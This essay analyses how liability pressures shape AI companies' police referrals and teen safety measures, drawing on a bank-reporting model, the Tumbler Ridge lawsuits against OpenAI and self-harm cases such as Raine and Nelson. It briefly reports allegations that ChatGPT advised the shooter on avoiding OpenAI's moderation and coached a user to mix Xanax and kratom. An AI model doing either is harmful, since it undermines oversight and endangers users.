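An earlier working paper, *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006), sets out the mathematics. A bank pays a small cost to check each transfer, which then looks either suspicious or ordinary. The check is sometimes wrong, so any transfer could be money laundering. A short form cannot hold everything the bank knows about the customer, so in the model the authorities learn only whether the bank filed a report. They investigate some transfers, and if they prove that an unreported one was laundering, they fine the bank.

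The bank will report even an ordinary-looking transfer if

β₀ × I₀ × F > c

where β₀ is the probability that such a transfer is laundering after all, I₀ is the probability that the authorities investigate an unreported transfer, F is the fine and c is the cost of filing a report. The bank can never be certain that a transfer is innocent, so β₀ is never zero. If the fine is high enough, reporting everything becomes the cheapest policy.

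As an invented example, suppose that 100 of every 10,000 transfers are laundering and that the bank's check is right 90 per cent of the time. The check flags 90 laundering transfers and 990 innocent ones. Suppose also that the authorities find half of the flagged transfers worth investigating. The model then gives these results.

| | Bank reports suspicious transfers | Bank reports every transfer |
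|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,080 | 10,000 |
| Share of reported transfers that are laundering | 1 in 12 | 1 in 100 |
| Investigations | 600 | 600 |
| Cases of laundering caught | 45 | 6 |

The authorities investigate the same number of transfers in both columns, but in the second they choose them at random. They would still catch six cases if the bank filed no reports, and the bank would save the cost of checking and filing.

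If a check costs $10 and a report costs $100, the formula also shows that the bank will check transfers and report only the suspicious ones when the fine is between about $344,000 and $13.3 million. If the fine is lower, the bank does better by not checking transfers at all. If it is higher, the bank will report everything. An ordinary-looking transfer has a 1 in 892 chance of being laundering, and the authorities investigate about 1 in 149 of the transfers that the bank doesn't report. The chance that not reporting such a transfer leads to a fine is therefore about 1 in 133,000, so a fine above about $13.3 million makes the expected penalty larger than the $100 cost of a report.

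Cheaper reporting makes the problem worse. If software cut the cost of a report to $1, checking would be worthwhile for the bank only if the fine were at least $167,000, but the bank would report everything once the fine exceeded about $133,000. No fine could then make the bank check without also making it report everything. Takáts's solution is to charge banks a fee for each report, and in this example $1 would be enough.

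Takáts also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. When the crime is more serious, the authorities investigate more, so a bank that fails to report it is already more likely to be caught. Raising the fine as well, as Congress did in the Patriot Act after the September 2001 attacks, could lead banks to report everything.

### Rising fines and falling prosecutions

Takáts compared the model with American figures from 1996 to 2004. FinCEN's fines for failing to file suspicious activity reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual filings by banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,000 reports a year through 2001 and by about 45,000 a year after that. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly level.

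In 2005 FinCEN complained that firms seemed to be filing "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". Takáts also mentions that a bank wrongly reported Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate, for money laundering.

This evidence fits the model but is weak. It follows one country over a few years, with no comparison group, and many other things changed after September 2001. The timing is also a problem, since prosecutions peaked three years before FinCEN issued its first fine for a missing SAR. Other penalties for laundering had been rising since 1996, but they included fines on individuals as well as banks.

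Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) had better data, from Italy. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, they compared banks before and after inspections with banks that had no inspection. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if the authorities took further action, and the increase was not limited to poor reports. This is evidence against the idea that pressure from regulators produces only useless reports. It is still consistent with Takáts's model, in which a moderate threat improves reporting and only an excessive one ruins it. The Italian banks may have been reporting too little to begin with.

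Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, found that firms' fear of sanctions increased the number of reports and lowered their quality in most countries, but not in the Netherlands.

A large number of reports may reflect more suspicious activity rather than defensive reporting. *Dirty Money* (Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, 2022) found that US banks under more pressure to make profits adopt laxer reporting policies, which attract criminal customers. Counties with more competition between banks had more SARs, apparently because they had more suspicious activity. Some banks therefore monitor their customers too little, even though the threat of fines encourages them to report too much.

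### How many reports do the authorities use?

Firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN. They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports, which the law requires for cash transactions above $10,000 whether or not they look suspicious.

Nobody knows what share of SARs helps solve a crime. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies largely do not collect data on how they use the reports or whether the reports affect their cases.

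The best partial figures come from the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. *The Bank Secrecy Act is broken*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, cites a count by Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, of about 275 IRS investigations in 2025 that began with a bank's report of any kind. FinCEN says that SARs started about 89 per cent of such cases, which makes roughly one new IRS investigation for every 20,000 SARs filed that year. The true yield is higher because this count covers only one agency. According to FinCEN's figures for the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), about 20,000 of the year's SARs, or 0.4 per cent, named people under investigation in five FBI programmes, including terrorism and organised crime.

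The reports look far more useful when measured by the share of investigations that involve them. IRS investigators searched the reports in 94 per cent of their cases, and in 89 per cent of the cases they opened, the main suspect already appeared in at least one report. In the FBI's complex financial crime programme, 39 per cent of active investigations were linked to a SAR or a currency report. Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* quotes the IRS's chief criminal investigator, Guy Ficco, who calls the filings "often the first signal that something isn't right".

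Law enforcement agencies resist cutting the number of suspicious activity reports (SARs). When GAO asked them about doubling the dollar thresholds, which would have reduced SARs by 21 per cent in 2018, they were generally concerned about losing information. A report that looks worthless when a bank files it may, years later, connect an account to a name that detectives are looking for. Government users ran 63.9 million searches of the data in 2025. In a FinCEN survey of users, about 90 per cent of respondents considered the data helpful in finding new leads, though FinCEN warns that too few people responded for the result to be reliable.

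In Takáts's model, a report only tells the authorities where to look first. A serious objection is that detectives can also search a database by name, so an extra million irrelevant reports may barely slow them down. But the number of searches doesn't show how many found something useful. The objection would also justify unlimited reporting, since any record about any person might help somebody later. The people in the database lose privacy, and most of them will never be suspects.

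### The Treasury's campaign against defensive filing

The Treasury has recently sided with the banks. In September 2025 John Hurley, the under secretary responsible for financial crime, said that reporting should provide useful information instead of "overwhelming the system with noise", according to the law firm Orrick (2025). Hurley also objected to the hours banks spend recording why they did not file a report.

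The next month FinCEN and the banking regulators published answers to common questions about SARs. They said a bank need not file one just because a customer's cash transactions come close to $10,000. It need not separately review a customer after filing to see whether the suspicious activity has continued, or document a decision not to file. PYMNTS reports that the law firm WilmerHale called the old habit "defensive documentation", which is assurance behaviour in the medical sense.

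The follow-up reviews show how such habits form. In October 2000 FinCEN suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a bank should report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Over time, people came to treat the suggestion as a requirement to review every reported customer. FinCEN took 25 years to say clearly that the law did not require these reviews. A bank that skipped one would have saved some staff time but risked criticism from an examiner, so few banks had a reason to test whether the reviews were required.

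In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a broader rule that would let firms concentrate on their riskiest customers. JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026) reports that Treasury officials criticised the existing system for too often measuring success by the volume of paperwork. The rule would also let FinCEN comment before another federal regulator takes significant action against a bank, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Proposed Rule Revising the AML Program Requirements for Financial Institutions*. This chance to comment resembles Takáts's advice to reduce the expected penalty, since a bank would have less to fear from a single strict examiner.

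The proposal does not address much of the problem. The consultancy K2 Integrity points out that it does not revise the SAR requirements or make agencies disclose more about how they use the reports. The proposal also does not charge banks for poor reports. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reported that members of Congress from both parties pressed FinCEN's director in July to raise the dollar thresholds. In late October the rule was still a proposal, and *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or just weaker.

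It is too early to say whether banks have changed their behaviour, because FinCEN's latest yearly figures end in September 2025, just before it published the answers. Past experience is not encouraging. Regulators also tried to reassure banks in 2005, and Takáts describes a memorandum in which one regulator stressed that it had no policy of zero tolerance. Firms now file about seven times as many SARs as in 2004, when they filed fewer than 700,000, though more kinds of firm must now file.

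### From fines to lawsuits

Regulators examine banks routinely and can fine them even if nobody can show an injury. A plaintiff suing an AI company must show an injury and usually has to persuade a court that the company could have prevented it. Banks therefore face steadier pressure, while an AI company faces a small chance of a very large loss. That difference affects the size of F in Takáts's formula and how often anyone imposes it, but the penalty is one-sided in both cases.

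Takáts applies the same reasoning to tort law. A manufacturer can lose a lawsuit for leaving out a warning about its product, but nobody sues over an unnecessary warning. Manufacturers therefore add more and more warnings, and customers stop reading them.

AI companies don't have the blanket immunity that banks have for their reports, but legislators could offer them something similar for reports made in good faith. For now, weak privacy torts and broad terms of use give them part of the same protection. They can also produce reports easily, because software has already found the conversation and can attach it to a message to the police. In Takáts's model, no fine can work when reports are easy to produce.

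A referral from an AI company can contain the user's own words, so the police can learn more from it than the authorities in the model learn from a bank's report. They can read ten referrals and put the most alarming first. But if a user seems about to attack someone, officers have to respond within hours. Law enforcement agencies defend SARs by saying that an unread report may prove useful in a later search. That defence doesn't help much here. A stored referral might help detectives after a shooting, but police with too many to read could miss the one that would have let them prevent it.

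## Police referrals after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff considered telling the police but closed the account instead. Eight months later, Van Rootselaar killed eight people, and by November 2026 OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting.

OpenAI has loosened its criteria for police referrals and published its first count of them. But the company was under other pressure besides the lawsuits, and it made the main change to the criteria before anyone sued over the shooting.

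### From the flag to the shooting

A complaint quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) attributes the flag to "gun violence activity and planning". In a letter to the Canadian government on 26 February 2026, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that staff had considered a referral but had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold.

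Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, and finally herself. She also injured about two dozen people.

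Later that month The Wall Street Journal revealed the ban. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* cites the newspaper's account that several reviewers had urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the authorities. Canadian ministers summoned the company's safety team to Ottawa on 24 February. According to The Logic, the justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that if changes did not come very quickly, "the government's going to be making changes".

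In O'Leary's letter two days later, OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and regular checks on the thresholds of its flagging software. O'Leary also wrote that the company had already made its referral criteria more flexible, and that under the new criteria it would refer the account it had banned in June.

Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reported in early March that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, had asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether each one should go to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). He was asking for far more scrutiny of old conversations than any court had ordered.

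### What the plaintiffs claim and OpenAI denies

In late April the families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for failing to alert the police and for aiding and abetting the shooting. On 2 September another 30 people who had been present made similar claims, and Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* puts the total at 37. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the new suits resulted from OpenAI walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

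The province announced its own suit on 21 September, and the local school district also sued. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reported that the province's attorney general had asked for the shooter's conversations without success.

The plaintiffs allege that two OpenAI employees who reviewed Van Rootselaar's account thought the user posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI maintains that the account did not meet its threshold for police referral. Altman has apologised for not alerting the police, but his apology is not an admission that the law required a report.

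OpenAI also defends the chatbot itself, telling the court that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Those figures don't cover what ChatGPT wrote the rest of the time. They could also help the plaintiffs, because that many refusals would have given OpenAI many chances to notice the shooter. Bot Mutiny also mentions a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT advised her on how to avoid OpenAI's moderation. If that is right, it would support an argument that OpenAI owed a duty because its product had added to the danger.

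OpenAI first tried to move the cases to British Columbia. In September it argued that they belonged there because the shooting involved the province's police, mental health services, gun laws and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. They added that under British Columbia's wrongful death rules, some families might recover little more than funeral costs. If so, moving the cases would limit damages much as a very strict cap would.

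In November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits, saying it had no duty to warn anyone. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had relied on the duty *Tarasoff* placed on therapists, arguing that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI answered that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law.

The company also argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. That argument seems to fit the claims about what ChatGPT wrote better than the claims about staff not calling the police.

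OpenAI repeated its no-duty argument on 7 December, days after the judge refused to keep the chat logs fully sealed. A ruling in its favour would be like those that have protected some landlords and banks. Until the court decides, AI companies have to guess what it will require of them.

### Looser criteria and a first count

OpenAI published its referral policy on 28 April. Mental health and behavioural experts help reviewers with difficult cases. The company may judge a risk imminent and credible even if the user has not mentioned a target, a means or a time.

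On that point the policy goes further than the law that governs therapists in California, who can be liable only if a patient threatens an identifiable victim. OpenAI has a reason to go further, because a therapist can ask a patient whom he means to hurt, while a reviewer sees only what the user chose to type. A person planning a school shooting may never name the school. But a target, a weapon and a date also best distinguish a plan from a fantasy. Without them, reviewers have to rely more on their own judgement and will refer more people who would never have hurt anyone.

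On 30 October OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, lists what the company left out:

- how many users or conversations the referrals came from
- which countries and agencies received them
- how many concerned threats to specific people
- how many led to arrests or charges
- how the total compared with earlier quarters

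OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including any of these figures.

Even so, 200 referrals a quarter is a small number. At that pace OpenAI would make about 800 a year worldwide, while American financial firms send the government about 13,000 suspicious activity reports a day. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse by the company for the first half of 2026, or roughly 300 for every police referral at the later quarterly rate. These reports are very different from police referrals, because American law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material they become aware of, and software can recognise known images. Still, the comparison suggests how large the numbers can become when reporting is compulsory and detection is automatic.

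OpenAI is evidently not overwhelming the police with referrals, but the count doesn't measure how many conversations are flagged or read beforehand. A company could flag and read millions of conversations to produce 200 referrals, and for most users any over-surveillance would occur during that flagging and reading.

### Three referrals that led to arrests

OpenAI claims that its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports as support. One was about a stalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Berrien's *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats* apparently describes the same case, in which a 25-year-old former bank analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month.

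A US man planned to wait for his ex-girlfriend with flowers outside her gym and shoot her if she rejected him, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. He told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, sent her photographs of the guns, and called and texted her repeatedly. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. He pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, and avoided prison under a plea deal.

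Nobody can know whether he would have killed her, but this is the most convincing of the three referrals because what he did outside the chat matched what he wrote in it.

The other report concerned a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. According to BBC Mundo's *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a su hijo*, he exchanged messages with ChatGPT for nearly two months in which police say he planned to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then kill himself. In one message he described offering somebody money to kill both him and his son. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

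The farmer spent 54 days in custody. Demirel's *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI'ı harekete geçirdi* (2026) attributes his release to delays in the investigation, so the release does not show that he was innocent. The court ordered him to wear an electronic tag and banned him from approaching his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's side of the conversation.

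That objection matters because a reader can't tell from the user's messages alone whether ChatGPT treated the exchange as fiction, tried to calm him or encouraged him. *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) also cites experts who stressed the need to examine the whole conversation. If the lawyer is right, the omission made the referral less useful to investigators and kept them from seeing anything that might have embarrassed OpenAI.

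Anthropic made the third referral, which led to a felony charge against a Florida woman. She had allegedly told Claude about a plan to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. The sheriff said she admitted using Claude like a "diary", and Wilkins infers that she did not know Anthropic's employees could read what she wrote. She may have been dangerous, but a threat that its writer expects nobody to read is weaker evidence of intent than guns and repeated phone calls.

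All three users had named a target. Reports this specific might well have met OpenAI's old criteria, so the cases don't show what the company gained by relaxing them.

In France, a less specific conversation led to an arrest. According to Particle News, a news summary site, a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. After an alert from the FBI, a French police tactical unit arrested him in April 2026. Officers found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a psychiatric history and was hospitalized against his will. The FBI may have found the conversation without a referral from OpenAI, so the company may not have been responsible.

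Known cases are also a poor sample of referrals. Reporters usually hear about a referral because somebody was arrested, so a police visit that ended with an apology would rarely make the news. OpenAI chose the two referrals that it publicised.

### One billion users and 100 planners

A company would want to be cautious about referrals because attackers are so rare that most of the users it flags may be harmless. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and software wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others in a year. The software will flag about a million harmless people. Even if it also catches all 100 planners, only about one in 10,000 flagged users is planning an attack.

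The last two rows of the table show the results if the reviewers correctly refer 90 of the 100 planners and also refer either 1 per cent or 0.07 per cent of the harmless people whose conversations they read.

| Group | Planners | Harmless users | Harmless users per planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | About 1 billion | About 10 million |
| Users the software flags | 100 | About 1 million | About 10,000 |
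| Users staff refer, with a 1% error rate | 90 | About 10,000 | About 110 |
| Users staff refer, with a 0.07% error rate | 90 | About 700 | About 8 |

The last row gives a total close to OpenAI's current pace of 800 referrals a year. To reach it, reviewers could refer only about one in 1,400 of the harmless people they looked at, a very demanding standard for staff who have never met the user. OpenAI's total may instead be low because reviewers miss many of the planners, and the count doesn't show which explanation is correct.

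At the 1 per cent error rate, whether the referrals do more good than harm depends on how many of the reported attacks the police stop. In the earlier invented example, an attack did $10 million of harm and a false report cost society $50,000, so ten thousand false reports would cost $500 million. If the police stopped every attack reported to them, they would prevent $900 million of harm, and the referrals would be worthwhile. If they stopped one in ten, they would prevent only $90 million, less than the cost of the false reports.

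At five minutes each, a million flags would take about 83,000 hours to review, less than a year's work for 50 full-time staff. A large AI company can easily afford that, so the cost of review will do little to stop it from making its software more sensitive.

The 0.1 per cent rate is per user, which is a favourable assumption about the software's accuracy. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of conversations, and each user had 100 conversations a year, it would produce 100 million false flags a year. The company would have to make the software less sensitive or leave most of the flags unread, and unread flags could be damaging evidence against it in a lawsuit.

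### Did the lawsuits change OpenAI's policy?

The order of events gives some evidence about what moved OpenAI.

| Date | Pressure on OpenAI | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Press coverage of violence linked to ChatGPT, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut | Stated that reviewers could report imminent threats to the police |
| Before 26 February 2026, exact date undisclosed | Complaints about suicides and violence, but no Tumbler Ridge suit | Loosened its referral criteria |
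| February 2026 | The shooting, news of the ban, and ministers' threat to legislate | Promised police contacts, better detection of returning users and checks on its flagging thresholds |
| 28 April 2026 | Seven lawsuits, about to become public | Published its referral policy |
| 30 October 2026 | More than 30 further lawsuits, and continuing publicity | Published its first referral count and announced new limits on ChatGPT |

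The looser criteria, the change that matters most for users, came before the Tumbler Ridge suits and probably before the shooting. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", but did not say when reviewers started using the new version. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer repeated questions about the date.

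Lawsuits could still have played a part. People were already blaming ChatGPT for suicides and killings in 2025, so OpenAI's lawyers could have foreseen a claim before the school shooting. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI's earlier statement about reporting users came amid coverage of such violence. But press coverage of the Connecticut deaths could have had the same effect even without the risk of a lawsuit.

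The April policy post has the closest link to the lawsuits. OpenAI published it while reporters were asking for comment on the seven new suits, and Harrison Dupré thinks the suits almost certainly prompted it. However, the criteria in the post are nearly the same as those in O'Leary's letter two months earlier. The suits may have led OpenAI to describe its policy publicly without changing how it treated users.

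The October announcement added further restrictions. ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and will be able to end a conversation with someone who keeps fixating on hurting another person. It will withhold practical information about weapons from teenagers even if they show no sign of violent intent. These limits are avoidance behaviour if OpenAI adopted them mainly for fear of lawsuits. But by then it had been under political pressure for eight months, and it may simply have thought the limits would save lives.

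Anthropic is not a defendant in the Tumbler Ridge suits, yet it reported a user, which suggests that a company doesn't have to be sued over a missed threat before it makes referrals. Anthropic is only a rough comparison, though, because its lawyers can follow the suits against OpenAI, so it isn't free from the fear of liability either.

OpenAI could largely settle whether the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits led it to refer more users to police by publishing its monthly numbers of flags, reviews and referrals since early 2025, along with the date of each change in its criteria. If referrals rose in late 2025 and stayed level after April 2026, the suits are very unlikely to have caused the rise. A jump just after April 2026, with no change in the number of threats, would suggest that they did. On current evidence, political pressure and publicity explain OpenAI's conduct at least as well as the fear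 of losing in court.

### The claim that OpenAI stayed silent to protect itself

The plaintiffs allege under-reporting rather than defensive over-reporting. According to the September complaints, OpenAI's safety investigators recommended telling the RCMP, but the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled them. The plaintiffs blame the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him, and allege that Altman approved the decision.

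OpenAI rejects this account. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, not to Lehane, and that public relations plays no part in referrals. The complaints make the allegation "on information and belief", which means the plaintiffs believe it but do not claim to know it first-hand. Emails and messages obtained in discovery could show who is right.

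The alleged motive is plausible in general, even if it played no part in this case. The earlier calculation assumed that a false report costs the company only $500, mostly in staff time. But a referral can also reveal that the company reads private conversations, or that its chatbot helped someone plan an attack. If the publicity cost the company $100,000, the company would report only if the chance of an attack was above about 1 per cent, twice the threshold that was best for society. Liability for missed threats would then have to be fairly strong just to offset the company's wish to avoid publicity.

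So a company might report too many obscure users, whose arrests attract little notice, and too few users whose conversations would embarrass the company. Readers couldn't detect either mistake from a total such as 200 referrals.

### The case for compulsory reporting

A legal duty to report would reduce the company's discretion. After O'Leary's letter, Eby argued that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when they face no consequences for missing one. He wanted a national minimum for every company. Canada's privacy law did not require private companies to report alarming behaviour to the police, though Solomon mentioned plans to update it.

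Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, also favours required reporting. Marple objects that under self-regulation, only the people who make money from the product examine its safety systems. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic, adds that restricting access to chatbots would not settle what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour from a user of any age.

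A common national threshold would also stop companies from competing for users by promising to report less. OpenAI says the shooter complained about ChatGPT's newer updates in the autumn of 2025, wrote that she would use another AI model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90 per cent. Stricter treatment at one company may therefore just move a dangerous user to another, which won't know about the earlier flags. In that case, the threshold would help only if the second company also detected the danger or the first had already reported it.

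Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, warns that a low threshold for reporting users to police could expose harmless people to "police investigations or worse". He also doubts that a duty to report would stop at chatbots, because the same reasoning applies to emails, text messages and documents stored online. Geist would instead require companies to publish their criteria and the number of people they report each year. If those criteria proved too strict, the government could develop uniform ones that balance safety and privacy better.

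Publishing the figures would be useful under either approach, but it would not have made OpenAI report Van Rootselaar. A law that copied the company's standard of "imminent and credible" risk would not have done so either, because OpenAI's staff had applied that standard in June 2025 and decided that the account did not meet it. Legislators would have to lower the threshold, which would mean more false reports, or let someone outside the company apply it.

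Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed the second option, in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations. Outside experts would have less reason to protect OpenAI's reputation, but they would also read the private conversations of many people whom OpenAI's staff would have cleared.

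## Self-harm lawsuits and the changes chatbot companies made

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs blame OpenAI for not protecting other people from one of its users. Separate lawsuits concern chatbot users who were themselves harmed, and these mostly blame the product's design. A company could respond by making its chatbot safer without monitoring users more closely. Companies have improved their products, but they have also increased monitoring and withdrawn services from teenagers.

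### Garcia, Raine and Nelson

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out his mother's account. She says he became addicted within a couple of months and talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media for his problems. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with one of the characters.

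His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google for product liability and wrongful death, among other claims. The defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment barred the claims and that the app was not a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the product claims proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her central holding that the app is a product where the claims concern its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". On that reasoning, product claims could cover a missing age check but not a character's opinions.

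A judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true, so the ruling did not decide whether the app was defective. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). ABC17 News reports that the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, on terms that were not immediately available. Because the case settled, there was no verdict, and courts in other states are free to disagree with Conway.

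Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, arguing that ChatGPT was a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept this theory, because they have typically treated software as a service rather than a product. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he described having had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

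In February 2026 a California judge ordered that Raine's case be coordinated with similar ones (Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the order covered twelve cases. By December there were 33, and the parties were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If it is a service, the families will have to prove negligence, and OpenAI's monitoring records will be more useful to its defence.

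Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died in May 2025 after combining alcohol, Xanax and kratom, a herbal drug. Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, a statement from his parents' lawyers, says ChatGPT coached him to mix Xanax and kratom and failed to recognise the signs that he was dying. His parents sued OpenAI in May 2026 for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They also rely on a state law against AI that appears to give advice from a licensed professional. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that they want damages and a court order pausing OpenAI's health products. According to Deseret News (2026), Nelson's mother also complains that nothing flagged his conversation.

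### What the companies introduced

Within days of the Raine suit, OpenAI promised parental controls, and it released them about a month later. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive notices of acute distress, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and turn off features such as its memory.

In January 2026 OpenAI began predicting which users are under 18, using account information and patterns such as the time of day they are active. An adult wrongly classified as under 18 can correct the error by sending a selfie or an identity document to an outside company. In May OpenAI added Trusted Contact, the adult counterpart to the notices for parents. Character.AI had gone further in November 2025, when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

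The table sorts these changes by what they do. The labels "assurance" and "avoidance" fit only if a company acted mainly out of fear of lawsuits, and outsiders can't observe that motive.

| Change | Kind | Data it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to respond better in a crisis | Better design | Little beyond the conversation itself |
| Time limits and switches for parents | Better design | A link between the two accounts |
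| Notices to parents | Assurance | Scanning and human review of a teenager's conversations |
| Trusted contacts | Assurance, with the user's agreement | Scanning, human review and the contact's details |
| Age prediction | Assurance | Activity patterns of all users, adults included |
| Identity checks | Assurance | A selfie or an identity document |
| Less detail for teenagers on dangerous subjects | Better design or avoidance, depending on the subject | Each user's likely age |
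| No open-ended chat for under-18s | Avoidance | Each user's likely age |

A chatbot company that bars teenagers has none of their conversations to monitor. But it must sort all its users by age to exclude them, which can mean collecting more data from everyone else.

Age prediction also makes mistakes. If a chatbot has 900 million adult users and the software wrongly classes 1 per cent of them as minors, nine million adults must prove their age or accept a version made for teenagers. The company could reduce that number by requiring stronger evidence that a user is a minor before it restricts an account, but it would then miss more teenagers. If the software misses a teenager who later dies, the parents can sue, whereas an adult who had to send in a selfie has little to sue over. Companies therefore have a legal reason to err towards treating adults as minors, and OpenAI has said it will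 use the under-18 version when in doubt.

Notifying parents involves a harder tradeoff. A parent who learns of a crisis in time may save a child's life. But some teenagers are in distress because of their parents, and others will stop confiding in a chatbot if it might alert their parents, as Justice Clark predicted patients would do with therapists. Trusted contacts avoid much of this problem because users choose who gets the alert.

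### The surveillance argument and the plaintiffs' reply

Techdirt argues that the Raine case shows how demands for liability backfire. After the suit, OpenAI described its human reviews and police referrals. Techdirt calls this a plan for much greater surveillance and says liability consistently leads to this result.

Techdirt's evidence is weak. In the passage it quotes, OpenAI describes the reviews in the present tense, so the practice may be older than the lawsuit. The passage also concerns threats to other people, whereas Raine was a danger to himself. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

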